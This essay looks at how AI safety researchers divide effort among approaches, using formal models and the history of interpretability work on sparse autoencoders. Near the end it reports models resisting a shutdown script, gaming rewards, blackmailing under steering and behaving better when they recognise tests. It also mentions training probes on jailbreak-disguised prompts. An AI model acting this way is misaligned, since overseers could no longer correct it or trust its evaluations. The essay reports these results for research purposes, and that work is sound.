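Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued early and explicitly for spreading researchers across different assumptions. Nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so some safety research would probably turn out to be useless, but having teams work under different assumptions made it more likely that at least one would be right. One team might assume that future systems will resemble current ones and another that they won't. Teams could also differ on whether to write down what an AI should do or have it learn from people, and on whether to study a single unified agent or a system of many separate parts. MIRI's work was controversial, but by this standard it was valuable because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions.

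A narrow target problem can undo the variety of approaches in a field. Imagine that a respected group asks researchers to stop a reinforcement-learning agent in a simple simulated world from gaming its reward. The problem is based on a guess that advanced AI will be an agent that learns by trial and error from rewards, and success is defined as good behaviour in the simulation. A hundred students take it up. Each can do careful work for years without having to decide whether the guess was right, because the group has already made it for them. Another student suspects that advanced AI will grow out of programs that predict text. She has no score on the shared problem, so her work looks like a failure to a reviewer who uses that score. If she is right, the hundred students have all relied on the same wrong guess, and hardly anyone has done the work they now need.

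Some safety researchers think the field made roughly this mistake by putting too much of its early effort into reinforcement learning. Perez remembers few alignment researchers working on language models around the time of GPT-3, which fits this view. But the early work on reinforcement learning was less of a waste than it might have seemed in 2020, because companies now use a great deal of reinforcement learning to train language models, and the models do game their rewards, much as Krakovna expected of advanced systems trained this way.

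Shared assumptions can reduce the chance that any research group solves a problem. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of success. If their chances are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If instead all ten rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being true, and each has an independent 50% chance of success when it is true, each group still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to just under 20%.

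*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that shared standards already favor the wrong work in interpretability. Researchers who study a model's internals put in extra effort, and others then compare their results with those of simpler methods that don't look inside the model. Work survives if it does well in this comparison, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. This is a reasonable way for a company to choose a safety tool it needs next month, but it does harm when people also use it to judge research meant to produce understanding.

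### Other ways that agendas become correlated

Researchers can end up with the same assumptions without sharing a target. Shimi worries that newcomers learn to see the problem as their mentors do. If a few funders pay for most of the work, applicants will learn what those funders like. Krakovna mentions one remedy, a lottery among proposals that pass a quality screen. Reviewers who share a standard can have the same effect as funders, even if no money is involved.

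Shared evidence is harder to avoid. If most teams run their experiments on the same few models, an oddity in one model can mislead all of them. Unpublished failures are also a problem. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* criticizes MIRI for keeping much of its work secret, so outsiders couldn't check what had failed or why. Some would repeat its mistakes and others would trust its judgement.

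Many newcomers also read the same few books and essays first. Someone who first learned about the subject through a story about AI suddenly becoming superintelligent may keep thinking in those terms even after rejecting the story. But plenty of established researchers know these texts well and agree with only parts of them.

Benson-Tilsen offers curiosity as a remedy for this. People find different things fun, so if they follow their own sense of fun, they will think about things that others aren't, and humanity will explore more. The comments under *Please don't throw your mind away* give good reason to doubt this. One reader found it convenient that the essay's examples of fun came from mathematics and physics, when most people prefer sport, drawing or dancing. Another hadn't enjoyed activities like the essay's examples as a child, but learned to in early adolescence from books that presented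 them as what smart people do. If members of a community learned what to be curious about from the same books, their curiosity is correlated too.

Planning for variety can only cover the differences that people have thought of. Krakovna ended her essay with a list of neglected assumptions for researchers to consider. It included modular systems and less popular kinds of learning agent, but not large language models, which became the centre of the field within a few years. The risk of such omissions is a reason to let some researchers follow interests that nobody can justify, even if many of those interests turn out to overlap.

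It is also hard to judge how correlated two agendas are. According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, newer groups such as ARC, Anthropic and Redwood Research differed from MIRI but were correlated with each other. A commenter replied that Anthropic's interpretability work was wildly different from MIRI's theory, and asked what an uncorrelated approach would look like. The writer explained that the contrast was between MIRI's ideas and approaches that would interest Christiano, and conceded "60% of this point". Two agendas can use different methods and still depend on the same guess about how AI will develop, so comparing their methods is not enough to show whether they are correlated.

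### Whether spreading out helps

People often borrow the case for variety from finance, but some alignment researchers think the comparison is a mistake. Investors diversify because they will give up some expected profit to reduce variance. AI safety researchers want to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, and the best way to do that might be for everyone to work on the most promising approach, especially if an approach is useless until it is mature.

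The objection is right about finance, but the example of the ten groups doesn't depend on anyone disliking variance. Solving a problem twice is worth little more than solving it once, so an eleventh group adds more if it can succeed where the other ten fail. How much more depends on how promising its approach is and how quickly returns fall as more people join the existing approaches. An approach with few researchers may also progress slowly at first, because research is hard to do alone.

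Seeking variety for its own sake has drawbacks. Researchers told to be different may give up careful reasoning too early and produce ideas that are merely strange. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* calls for many more approaches, but acknowledges that the field may lack the money or time for them and that the answer could come from going deeper into an existing one.

Soares has raised nearly the opposite worry to the one about correlated agendas. He thinks the strongest alignment researchers don't "stack": adding more of them doesn't speed up the work proportionally, because each tends to start a new agenda that has too little in common with the others for their work to add up. This is compatible with his wish for two hundred people on a hundred uncorrelated agendas, since more agendas can raise the chance that one of them is right without making any of them faster.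 But that would put only two people on each agenda, and if the right one needs twenty people for ten years, those two may not finish in time.

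## Mathematical models of how to divide researchers among approaches

Philosophers of science have studied how to divide researchers among approaches since well before alignment was a field. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with a fable about the eighteenth-century chemists who gave up the phlogiston theory of burning for Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49 until noon one day, when an experiment reverses the odds. If every chemist follows the evidence, all of them work on phlogiston in the morning and none do soon after noon. Each chemist has behaved rationally, but anyone assigning chemists to theories would want some on each while the evidence was so close.

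### Ten researchers and two approaches

Kitcher's model assigns each approach a return function, which gives the chance that the approach succeeds if n people work on it. The chance is zero when nobody works on the approach, rises as people join, and then levels off, because some approaches won't work however many people try them.

Suppose ten researchers can each work on approach A or approach B. With n researchers, A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ). A has a 30% chance of success with one researcher and a 45% chance with two, while the tenth adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. If A and B succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are their separate chances of success.

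| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one works | Prize chance for each person on A | Prize chance for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.060 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.659 | 0.067 | 0.150 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.688 | 0.075 | 0.113 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.702 | 0.085 | 0.088 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.706 | 0.098 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.703 | 0.116 | 0.058 |

With all ten researchers on approach A, the group has a 60% chance of success. With six on A and four on B, it has a 71% chance, because moving the four lowers A's chance by less than one percentage point and gives B a 28% chance.

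Researchers who each join the likelier approach will miss the better split, because all ten will choose A. Knowing what their colleagues are doing doesn't help, because A with one person on it (30%) is still very slightly likelier to succeed than B with all ten (29.97%), so anyone who wants to be on the approach that works should pick A. To find the better split, they have to ask how much they would add to the group's chance of success. The tenth person on A adds almost nothing, but would add six percentage points by starting on B. If all ten cared only about the group's success and knew these numbers, they would keep moving until six were left on A. Kitcher calls this an altruistic ideal of rationality and thinks it is rather different from what philosophers usually mean by "rationality". Perez comes close to this ideal when he leaves an idea to a group that is already pursuing it.

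For return functions of this shape, Kitcher derives the best number of people to put on A:

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

Here N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the ceilings for A and B, and k measures how quickly an approach responds to extra people. In the example k is ln 2, and the formula gives 5.5. This is slightly below six because Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that A and B can't both work. The formula also implies that it is best to put everyone on A if there are few researchers, if approaches respond slowly to effort, or if B has much worse prospects.

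### Credit for the first discoverer

Kitcher then imagined a community of "ruthless egoists" who only want the prize for solving the problem. If an approach works, everyone on it has an equal chance of the prize. The last two columns of the table give each person's chance. When all ten people work on A, each has a 6% chance. One person alone on B would have a 15% chance, so someone moves, and then a second and a third follow. A fourth would drop from 8.5% to 7% by moving, so the split settles at seven on A and three on B, which gives the group a 70% chance of success. That is almost as good as the best possible split, and much better than having all ten on the approach more likely to work.

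Scientists follow a similar rule, called the priority rule: whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, and people who were about to make it get very little. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens explains the rule as a way of allocating researchers. He argues that it works especially well when later successes add little to the first. In the example, suppose that A and B can both work, that each is equally likely to succeed first if both do, and that only the first group shares the credit. B becomes less attractive, because A may succeed before it does. The researchers now settle at eight on A and two on B, with a 69% chance of success.

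Credit works less well when an approach needs several people before it gets anywhere. Kitcher also considered return functions that rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If an approach needs m people to reach its ceiling p, its chance with n people (n up to m) is

p × [3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³]

If the ceilings stay at 0.6 and 0.3 and m is 4, each of ten researchers on A has a 6% chance of the prize. A researcher who moves to B alone has a 4.7% chance, so nobody moves alone. If two move together, each has a 7.5% chance. A third then gains by joining them, and the group settles with seven on A and three on B. Kitcher concluded that science can benefit when laboratory directors who change direction bring their students along. If most alignment agendas need several people to get started, funders may increase variety more by backing a few small teams than by backing many people who each work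 alone.

Strevens's later paper *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) considers several causes of herding, a failure of the system in which one research programme ends up with far more people than it should have. Competition can also lower the quality of the work. In the economic model in Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025), scientists choose how long to work on a project, knowing that someone else may publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them and do them worst.

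These models also assume that the first discovery is real. The forum essay *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* suggests that people who want glory might publish fraudulent results, and supposes Kitcher would answer that they have too much to lose if others find out. But others will only find out if they check the results, and Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the priority rule discourages this because someone who repeats an experiment isn't first. Romero thinks the case for the rule depends on strong assumptions about how well findings replicate.

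### What correlation does to the numbers

The 71% in the example depends on A and B being independent. The correlation r between two agendas is 0 if the success of one is no guide to the success of the other, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. If each has a chance p of success, the chance that both work is p² + r·p(1 − p). Adding their separate chances counts that case twice, so the chance that at least one works is

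2p − p² − r·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.3, this probability is 51% at r = 0, 40.5% at r = 0.5 and 30% at r = 1, where the second agenda adds nothing to it.

If two agendas each have probability p of success and their outcomes have correlation r, funding the second adds p(1 − p)(1 − r) to the chance that at least one succeeds. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.5, that is 10.5 percentage points. An independent agenda with only a 15% chance of success would add the same amount (0.15 × 0.7). So a funder who already supports one agenda at 30% should be indifferent between a second 30% agenda with a correlation of 0.5 and an independent 15% agenda. Reviewers who score each proposal separately will always prefer the 30% agenda.

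Correlation can also be negative. Kitcher's assumption that A and B can't both work is the extreme case, and it makes splitting look better than it would if they were independent. With positive correlation, splitting can stop being worthwhile. For agendas with unequal chances a and b and correlation r, the chance that both work is ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). If six people work on A and four on B, the group's chance of success falls from 71% with no correlation to 64% at r = 0.3. At about r = 0.48 it is 60%, the same as with all ten on A.

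Independence matters even more for high-variance bets. Twenty independent projects with a 5% chance each give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), slightly higher than the chance with ten people on A. If the twenty projects are fully correlated, the chance is 5%. If they consist of four independent ideas, each copied by five teams, it is 19%.

A shared assumption can greatly reduce the chance that at least one project succeeds, even if it correlates any two projects only weakly. Suppose twenty projects rely on an assumption that has a 25% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has an independent 20% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project then has a 5% chance overall, and the correlation between any two is only about 0.16. Compared with independent projects that each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one success falls from 9.75% to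 9% for a pair, but from 64% to 25% for all twenty. A funder could compare the projects two at a time, find every pair reasonably different, and still have lost most of the benefit of funding twenty.

### Searching an unknown landscape

In Kitcher's model, everyone knows which approaches exist and how promising they are. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models scientists who have to find this out. It represents a research topic as a 101 by 101 grid of squares. Each square is an approach, which combines a question, instruments, analysis and background theory, and neighbouring squares are similar approaches. The height of a square is the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. The scientists start on the flat part and learn the height of a square only when they or another scientist visits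 it.

Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. Controls ignore everyone else and try to climb. Followers prefer neighboring squares that others have visited, and move to the highest of these. Mavericks avoid visited squares. Groups of ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, after 80 steps on average, while groups of ten followers never found both. A community of 400 followers explored 17% of the hills, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks were helping followers who had got stuck. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they suggested that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks.

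Much of this result came from programming errors, which weakens it as an argument for funding a few unconventional alignment researchers. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) read the original code for *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* and found errors in two rules. One made the controls stand still 98% of the time on flat ground. The other affected the followers, which were supposed to move to a visited square if it was higher than their own, but the code had "higher or equal". A follower alone on flat ground would therefore take one step, return to the square it had just left, and keep moving between the two forever. Alexander and colleagues corrected both rules and ran the simulation again.

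| Ten scientists | Found both peaks, original | Average steps, original | Found both peaks, corrected | Average steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The mavericks' advantage disappeared. With 200 scientists and 500 steps, controls explored 89% of the hills, mavericks 51% and followers 29%. Alexander and colleagues also counted separately what each group found in mixed communities. When they added 50 mavericks to 100 followers, the share that the followers explored fell from 23% to 21%, so the mavericks had found things themselves but hadn't helped the followers.

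*Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language, but this doesn't show whether the code implemented the intended rules. It also found that small changes to the rules for individual scientists can matter a great deal.

Alexander and colleagues also had a more general objection, which would apply even if the code had been right. On Weisberg and Muldoon's smooth hills, approaches similar to a good one are usually good too, so learning from others helps. To test what happens when this isn't so, Alexander and colleagues modelled a scientist's position as a list of propositions that the scientist accepts or rejects, where the value of accepting one depends on which others the scientist accepts. Whenever a change helped one scientist, all the others copied it. Copying made essentially no difference to how well scientists ended up doing when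 the values were random, but it sped up progress when the values followed a regular pattern, in one case from 928 steps to 198. Whether alignment researchers should build on each other's successes therefore depends partly on whether methods similar to a good one also tend to be good, which they can't know in advance.

In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2015), Johanna Thoma drew a different lesson from the same model. She pointed out that even in Weisberg and Muldoon's own results, communities made up entirely of mavericks did best, so the results never supported a mixture. She blamed two modelling choices: followers spent much of their time repeating work that others had finished, which few scientists would want to do, and nobody could see or move further than the next square. In Thoma's version, everyone avoids repetition. Explorers move as far as they can from other people's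 work, while extractors look for an unvisited square close to the best thing someone else has found.

When scientists could move only one square at a time, groups made up only of explorers did best. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of what there was to find, compared with 8% for an even mixture. When scientists could move three or more squares, mixed groups did best and groups of only explorers did worst. Mixed groups also had more consistent results. At a range of ten squares, the standard deviation after 150 rounds was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone, but only 3.1 when 40% of the group were explorers. When everyone could move anywhere, progress slowed again because extractors rushed to the higher hill and neglected the lower one.

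This supports a mixture of bottom-up explorers and extractors, who develop what the explorers find, as long as the extractors can understand the explorers' work and switch to it. Otherwise, Thoma's explorers are little use to anyone else. But Thoma kept the smooth landscape with two hills, so Alexander and colleagues' objection about rugged landscapes still applies. The model also shows why a field may have too few explorers. At a range of ten, an extractor found more than four times as much as an explorer, so a scientist trying to make as many important discoveries as possible would become an extractor, even if the community needed another explorer. Thoma suggests that prestige and grants for novelty may offset this incentive.

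### When everyone hears the same results

Kevin Zollman's models, published in 2007 and 2010, concern who shares results with whom. In these models, doctors have two treatments and don't know which is better. Each doctor gives some patients the treatment that currently looks better, then updates on their own results and those of connected colleagues. If the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one 55%, the new treatment will cure fewer than half the patients in a ten-patient test about 26% of the time. If every doctor hears about a few such unlucky tests, they may all go back to the old treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show their mistake.

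If each doctor hears from only a few others, unlucky results in one place don't reach everyone, and somebody is likely to keep testing the new treatment. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right. Stubbornness could have the same effect, because doctors with strong opinions keep testing the treatment they favour for longer. But stubborn doctors who seldom heard from each other could take far too long to agree.

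Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) tested how far this result extends. They found that less communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, small tests and treatments of nearly equal quality. Otherwise, well-connected groups were about as accurate as less connected ones, and faster. Large tests leave hardly any misleading results to spread. In the example, if the new treatment were tested on 1,000 patients, the chance of it curing fewer than half of them would be less than 0.1%.

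Alignment is probably closer to the hard cases, because the field is small and its evidence is noisy. But the doctors in Zollman's model can count how many patients recover, whereas an alignment experiment may measure the wrong thing. If it does, separate groups that run the same experiment will all be misled, however little they talk to each other.

### Where alignment may not fit

Researchers don't know the success probabilities that Kitcher's model needs, but this matters less for the decision to split than it might seem. Suppose the ten researchers have A and B the wrong way round, so that B has the 60% ceiling. Their chance of success is then 30% if they all work on A and 70% if they split evenly. An even split also gives them 70% if their estimates were right, which is less than half a percentage point below the best possible split. Mistakes about correlation are harder to guard against,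 because a split only helps to the extent that the two approaches can fail separately.

The models also assume that one success is enough. That is reasonable for Kitcher's example of finding the structure of a molecule, but safe AI may require several things at once, perhaps a training method that gives a model good goals and a way to test whether it worked. If two agendas must both succeed and each has a 30% chance, correlation raises the chance that both do, from 9% at r = 0 to 19.5% at r = 0.5 and 30% at r = 1. It makes sense to want independence among rival solutions to one part of the problem, but teams working on parts that must fit together may do better if they share assumptions.

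In the calculations so far, a failed approach costs nothing except people's time. Kitcher comes closest to including harm when he turns from methods to theories. In that version, a community gains u₁ if everyone works on the true theory and loses u₁ if everyone works on the false one. If it splits, it gains a smaller amount u₂ if the evidence settles the matter, and otherwise nothing. With q₁ and q₂ as the probabilities that each theory is true, and p as the chance that the true one overcomes its problems when enough people work on it, splitting is better if

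p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, p is 0.5, and u₂ is half of u₁, the left side is 2.5 times the right. But Kitcher makes what he calls a "very optimistic assumption", that any theory which overcomes all its problems is correct, so a divided community in his model may fail to reach a verdict but never reaches a wrong one.

An alignment method may pass every available test and still fail on a more capable model. Suppose each of twenty independent projects has a 5% chance of finding a real solution and a 5% chance of finding a false one that convinces everybody, and a company adopts the first convincing solution. The company ends up with a real solution 44% of the time, a false one 44% of the time, and nothing 12% of the time. With a single project, it would adopt a false one only 5% of the time. If adopting a false solution is much worse than waiting, the extra nineteen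 projects may make things worse. If better tests caught four out of five false solutions, the same twenty projects would give the company a real solution 59% of the time and a false one 12% of the time.

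## Interpretability's move from full understanding to targeted tasks

In 2023, many researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, took up the same tool, the sparse autoencoder. It splits a model's internal activity into features that, ideally, people can understand. The researchers didn't know the tool's chances of success, whereas Kitcher's model treats such chances as known. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team that had spent much of the previous year on sparse autoencoders said the field had probably put too much effort into them.

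### Why the tool spread

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers would like to read a concept off each number, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each concept is a pattern across the whole list, and only a few are active at once. If x is the list of activations and f₁ to fₘ are the concept patterns, then

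x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where most of the strengths a₁ to aₘ are zero.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover this sum without being told what the concepts are. It converts x into feature strengths z₁ to zₘ, then uses them to rebuild a copy of x, written x̂, from patterns of its own. Training lowers

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalises a bad copy, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. These turned 2,304 numbers into 73,728 possible features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

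The first studies, on small models, found features for things like DNA sequences and legal language. Researchers soon scaled the method to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. In a progress update from this period, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were doing more basic science on sparse autoencoders and scaling them to larger models.

The team hoped sparse autoencoders would give a readable version of any activation, which would have made much of the rest of interpretability easier. The autoencoders could also reveal things nobody had thought to look for, which appeals to people worried about hidden goals. Researchers could score each design by how accurately it reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, and a better score counted as progress. Improving the score became a narrow target problem that stood in for the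 harder question of whether the features were the ones the model used.

### The probing test

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to check a sparse autoencoder's features against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind, who reported the results in March 2025, reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. The researchers looked for a task that other people cared about and that they could describe without mentioning interpretability.

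The team chose to detect harmful requests with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe uses all the activations, while a sparse probe uses only a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

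The training set had 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. The team disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to break its rules. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as questions about how many words a dangerous request contained. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training set.

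Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe would score the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time. Probes using a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fitted it well and did well on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost relevant information. Even a full linear probe did worse on the copy x̂ than on the original activations.

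Sparse autoencoders did help the team find misleading clues in the training data. One of the best features for separating the two kinds of training prompt responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates what the autoencoders contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), found such clues with simpler methods too. They also looked for an advantage in difficult conditions and could not build a combination of probes that consistently gained from including sparse autoencoders.

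Smith and colleagues also became less sure of their prediction. "Harmful intent" may not consist of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might perform worse than a linear probe. Or these autoencoders may have missed the right concepts, and better ones would do well.

### Unlearning, and the decision to stop

Another test was unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. They kept only questions that a small Gemma model got right in all 24 orderings of the four answers, so that lucky guesses wouldn't count as knowledge.

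One feature responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. Setting it to zero made no noticeable difference to the model's answer to a question about bats and antibiotic resistance, which the model still got right with over 99% confidence. Forcing it to a large enough negative value made the model choose a wrong answer just as confidently, with little effect on other text. To remove more knowledge, Farrell and colleagues had to change ten or more features together. Compared with an existing method that retrains the model's weights, this reduced accuracy more on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, but left the model better at predicting ordinary web text. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends a modified version of the technique.

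There was a similar dispute about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its activations. One paper reported that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders, and another replied that sparse autoencoders can win. (Both titles appear under the lyrics of *Methodological disaster zone*, a rap about interpretability methods on a Stanford website.)

Smith and colleagues were troubled that, after so much work, hardly anyone had found a compelling task where sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods. This concerned them more than any single negative result, none of which they considered decisive. They moved most of their effort elsewhere, kept autoencoders as one tool among several, and said others should still work on the method's limitations.

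The evidence behind this decision was correlated. The probing study and the main unlearning comparison both used autoencoders from DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, and Arthur Conmy worked on both studies. A flaw specific to that collection could have spoiled both results.

### What the scores had measured

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, is more self-critical. The team felt that, in the first six months after the 2023 paper that started their work on sparse autoencoders, they had learned little about whether the tool could do what they hoped. They had shown that nothing broke at larger scale and found designs with smaller reconstruction errors, but they didn't know what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be for the features to be useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion to the study by Kantamneni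 and colleagues, also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

Korznikov and colleagues tested this by making artificial activations from 3,200 patterns they had chosen. They gave each autoencoder the correct total number of features and the correct number to use at once. When some patterns were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders' copies of the activations captured about 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the patterns, nearly all common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

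They then went back to real language models and trained autoencoders with some parts held at or close to random values. If the usual scores detect meaningful features, these autoencoders should have scored much worse than fully trained ones.

| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the copy | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well people or models can explain the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
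| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random versions could still learn something. In one, each pattern had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a learned component of up to 0.6. Even so, the restricted versions did about as well as the unrestricted ones on probing and editing, which are both practical tasks. This is a problem for anyone who hopes such tasks will show whether a tool works, since a task is good evidence for a tool only if a bad tool would fail it.

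Other results from 2026 are more favorable to sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports that their features beat ordinary activations at matching mathematical statements across formal proof languages, by 0.03 to 0.30 on its score. On program code the differences were small and went both ways, and comparing the text directly did better in all seven programming languages. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to stop autoencoders from discarding useful information by specifying in advance which tasks to protect. In an artificial test, this reduced the damage to those tasks by about 25%, with no loss in reconstruction quality. But having to name the tasks first gives up part of the original appeal of sparse autoencoders, which was finding things nobody was looking for.

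### The pragmatic procedure

*A Pragmatic Vision* replaces full reverse-engineering with a method for choosing projects. The ultimate goal is a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Researchers can't test progress toward that goal directly, so they choose a stepping-stone that would help, which the paper calls a North Star. They then choose a proxy task that they can try on today's models to check whether they are getting closer to the North Star.

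For example, a model may behave better when it recognises a test, so one North Star is to stop models from acting differently when tested. The proxy task is to find a current model that does this and try to suppress the difference. Before starting, researchers should ask whether success would convince them that they had moved toward the North Star, and choose another task if it wouldn't.

Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. The team did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the written reasoning suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. Once the team made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside it. The explanation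 may not hold for every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

The procedure allows limited bottom-up research. A researcher can follow curiosity without a proxy task, preferably on a current model that already does something concerning, but should set a deadline. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. At the deadline, the researcher looks for a proxy task that would confirm the finding, even one invented to fit it, and should extend the deadline at most once. A confirmed prediction about how a change will affect the model's behaviour is enough, and is stronger evidence than a claim that a feature looks meaningful.

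Sparse autoencoders can do well under these rules. While using them to study why models make things up, two researchers supervised by the team came across features that seemed to track whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Changing these features could make the model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to a simple question.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

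The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in scenarios that encouraged misbehavior, such as a chance to delete evidence against itself. Its measured misalignment rate was 0%, but its responses often stated that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to reduce this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%.

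The researchers made some of the steering patterns from pairs of sentences. One sentence said that the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other said that it was simply having a conversation. Subtracting the model's activations for one sentence from its activations for the other gave a pattern related to being tested, which the researchers could then suppress. DeepMind's team found it striking that such a simple method worked as well as anything from the much larger effort on sparse autoencoders.

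In the main test in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which used 100 prompts, the highest rate of misbehaviour that any pattern produced was 8–9%. Most patterns produced 1–5% or none. The researchers had also adjusted the steering strength to get the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent, so 8% is closer to the maximum found in a search than to the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Ten random features produced no misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model. But Anthropic couldn't rule out that a pattern also represented something about ethics, or that steering made the model reason less carefully.

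In scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50, but in scenarios about financial crime it stayed at zero. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the main scenarios without steering. Awareness of testing therefore explained some of the improvement, but probably not all.

Sparse autoencoders contributed more than DeepMind's summary suggests. Anthropic used them to find features that had become more active during training, including one for fake or suspicious content. Suppressing that feature in longer simulated conversations led to several kinds of concerning behaviour. Sentence pairs were an easy way to suppress something the researchers had already thought of, but the autoencoders helped them find what had changed during training.

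In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Lindsey's way of working

DeepMind's team uses the Sonnet 4.5 work as an example of a focused project, which starts from a theory of change and proceeds to a proxy task. That sequence explains well why the result matters, but Lindsey's team didn't find the result that way. By the DeepMind team's account, the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use, and the steered model blackmailed people more often.

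Lindsey's team usually starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries things until it understands it. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, for example, a researcher who aimed for the highest misalignment rate could have ended up with a pattern that just made the model worse. Another project began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two on it without a clear goal before finding a pattern that seemed to correspond to that character. They arrived at tasks only after that, such as testing whether strengthening the pattern makes a model harder to jailbreak.

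The two-week limit might have ended that project. DeepMind's team acknowledges that the project might have failed if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start. It attributes Lindsey's success to good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to find. The team thinks most researchers have neither advantage and need stricter limits. This is plausible, but it makes the rule hard to test, because good judgement is easiest to recognise after somebody has succeeded.

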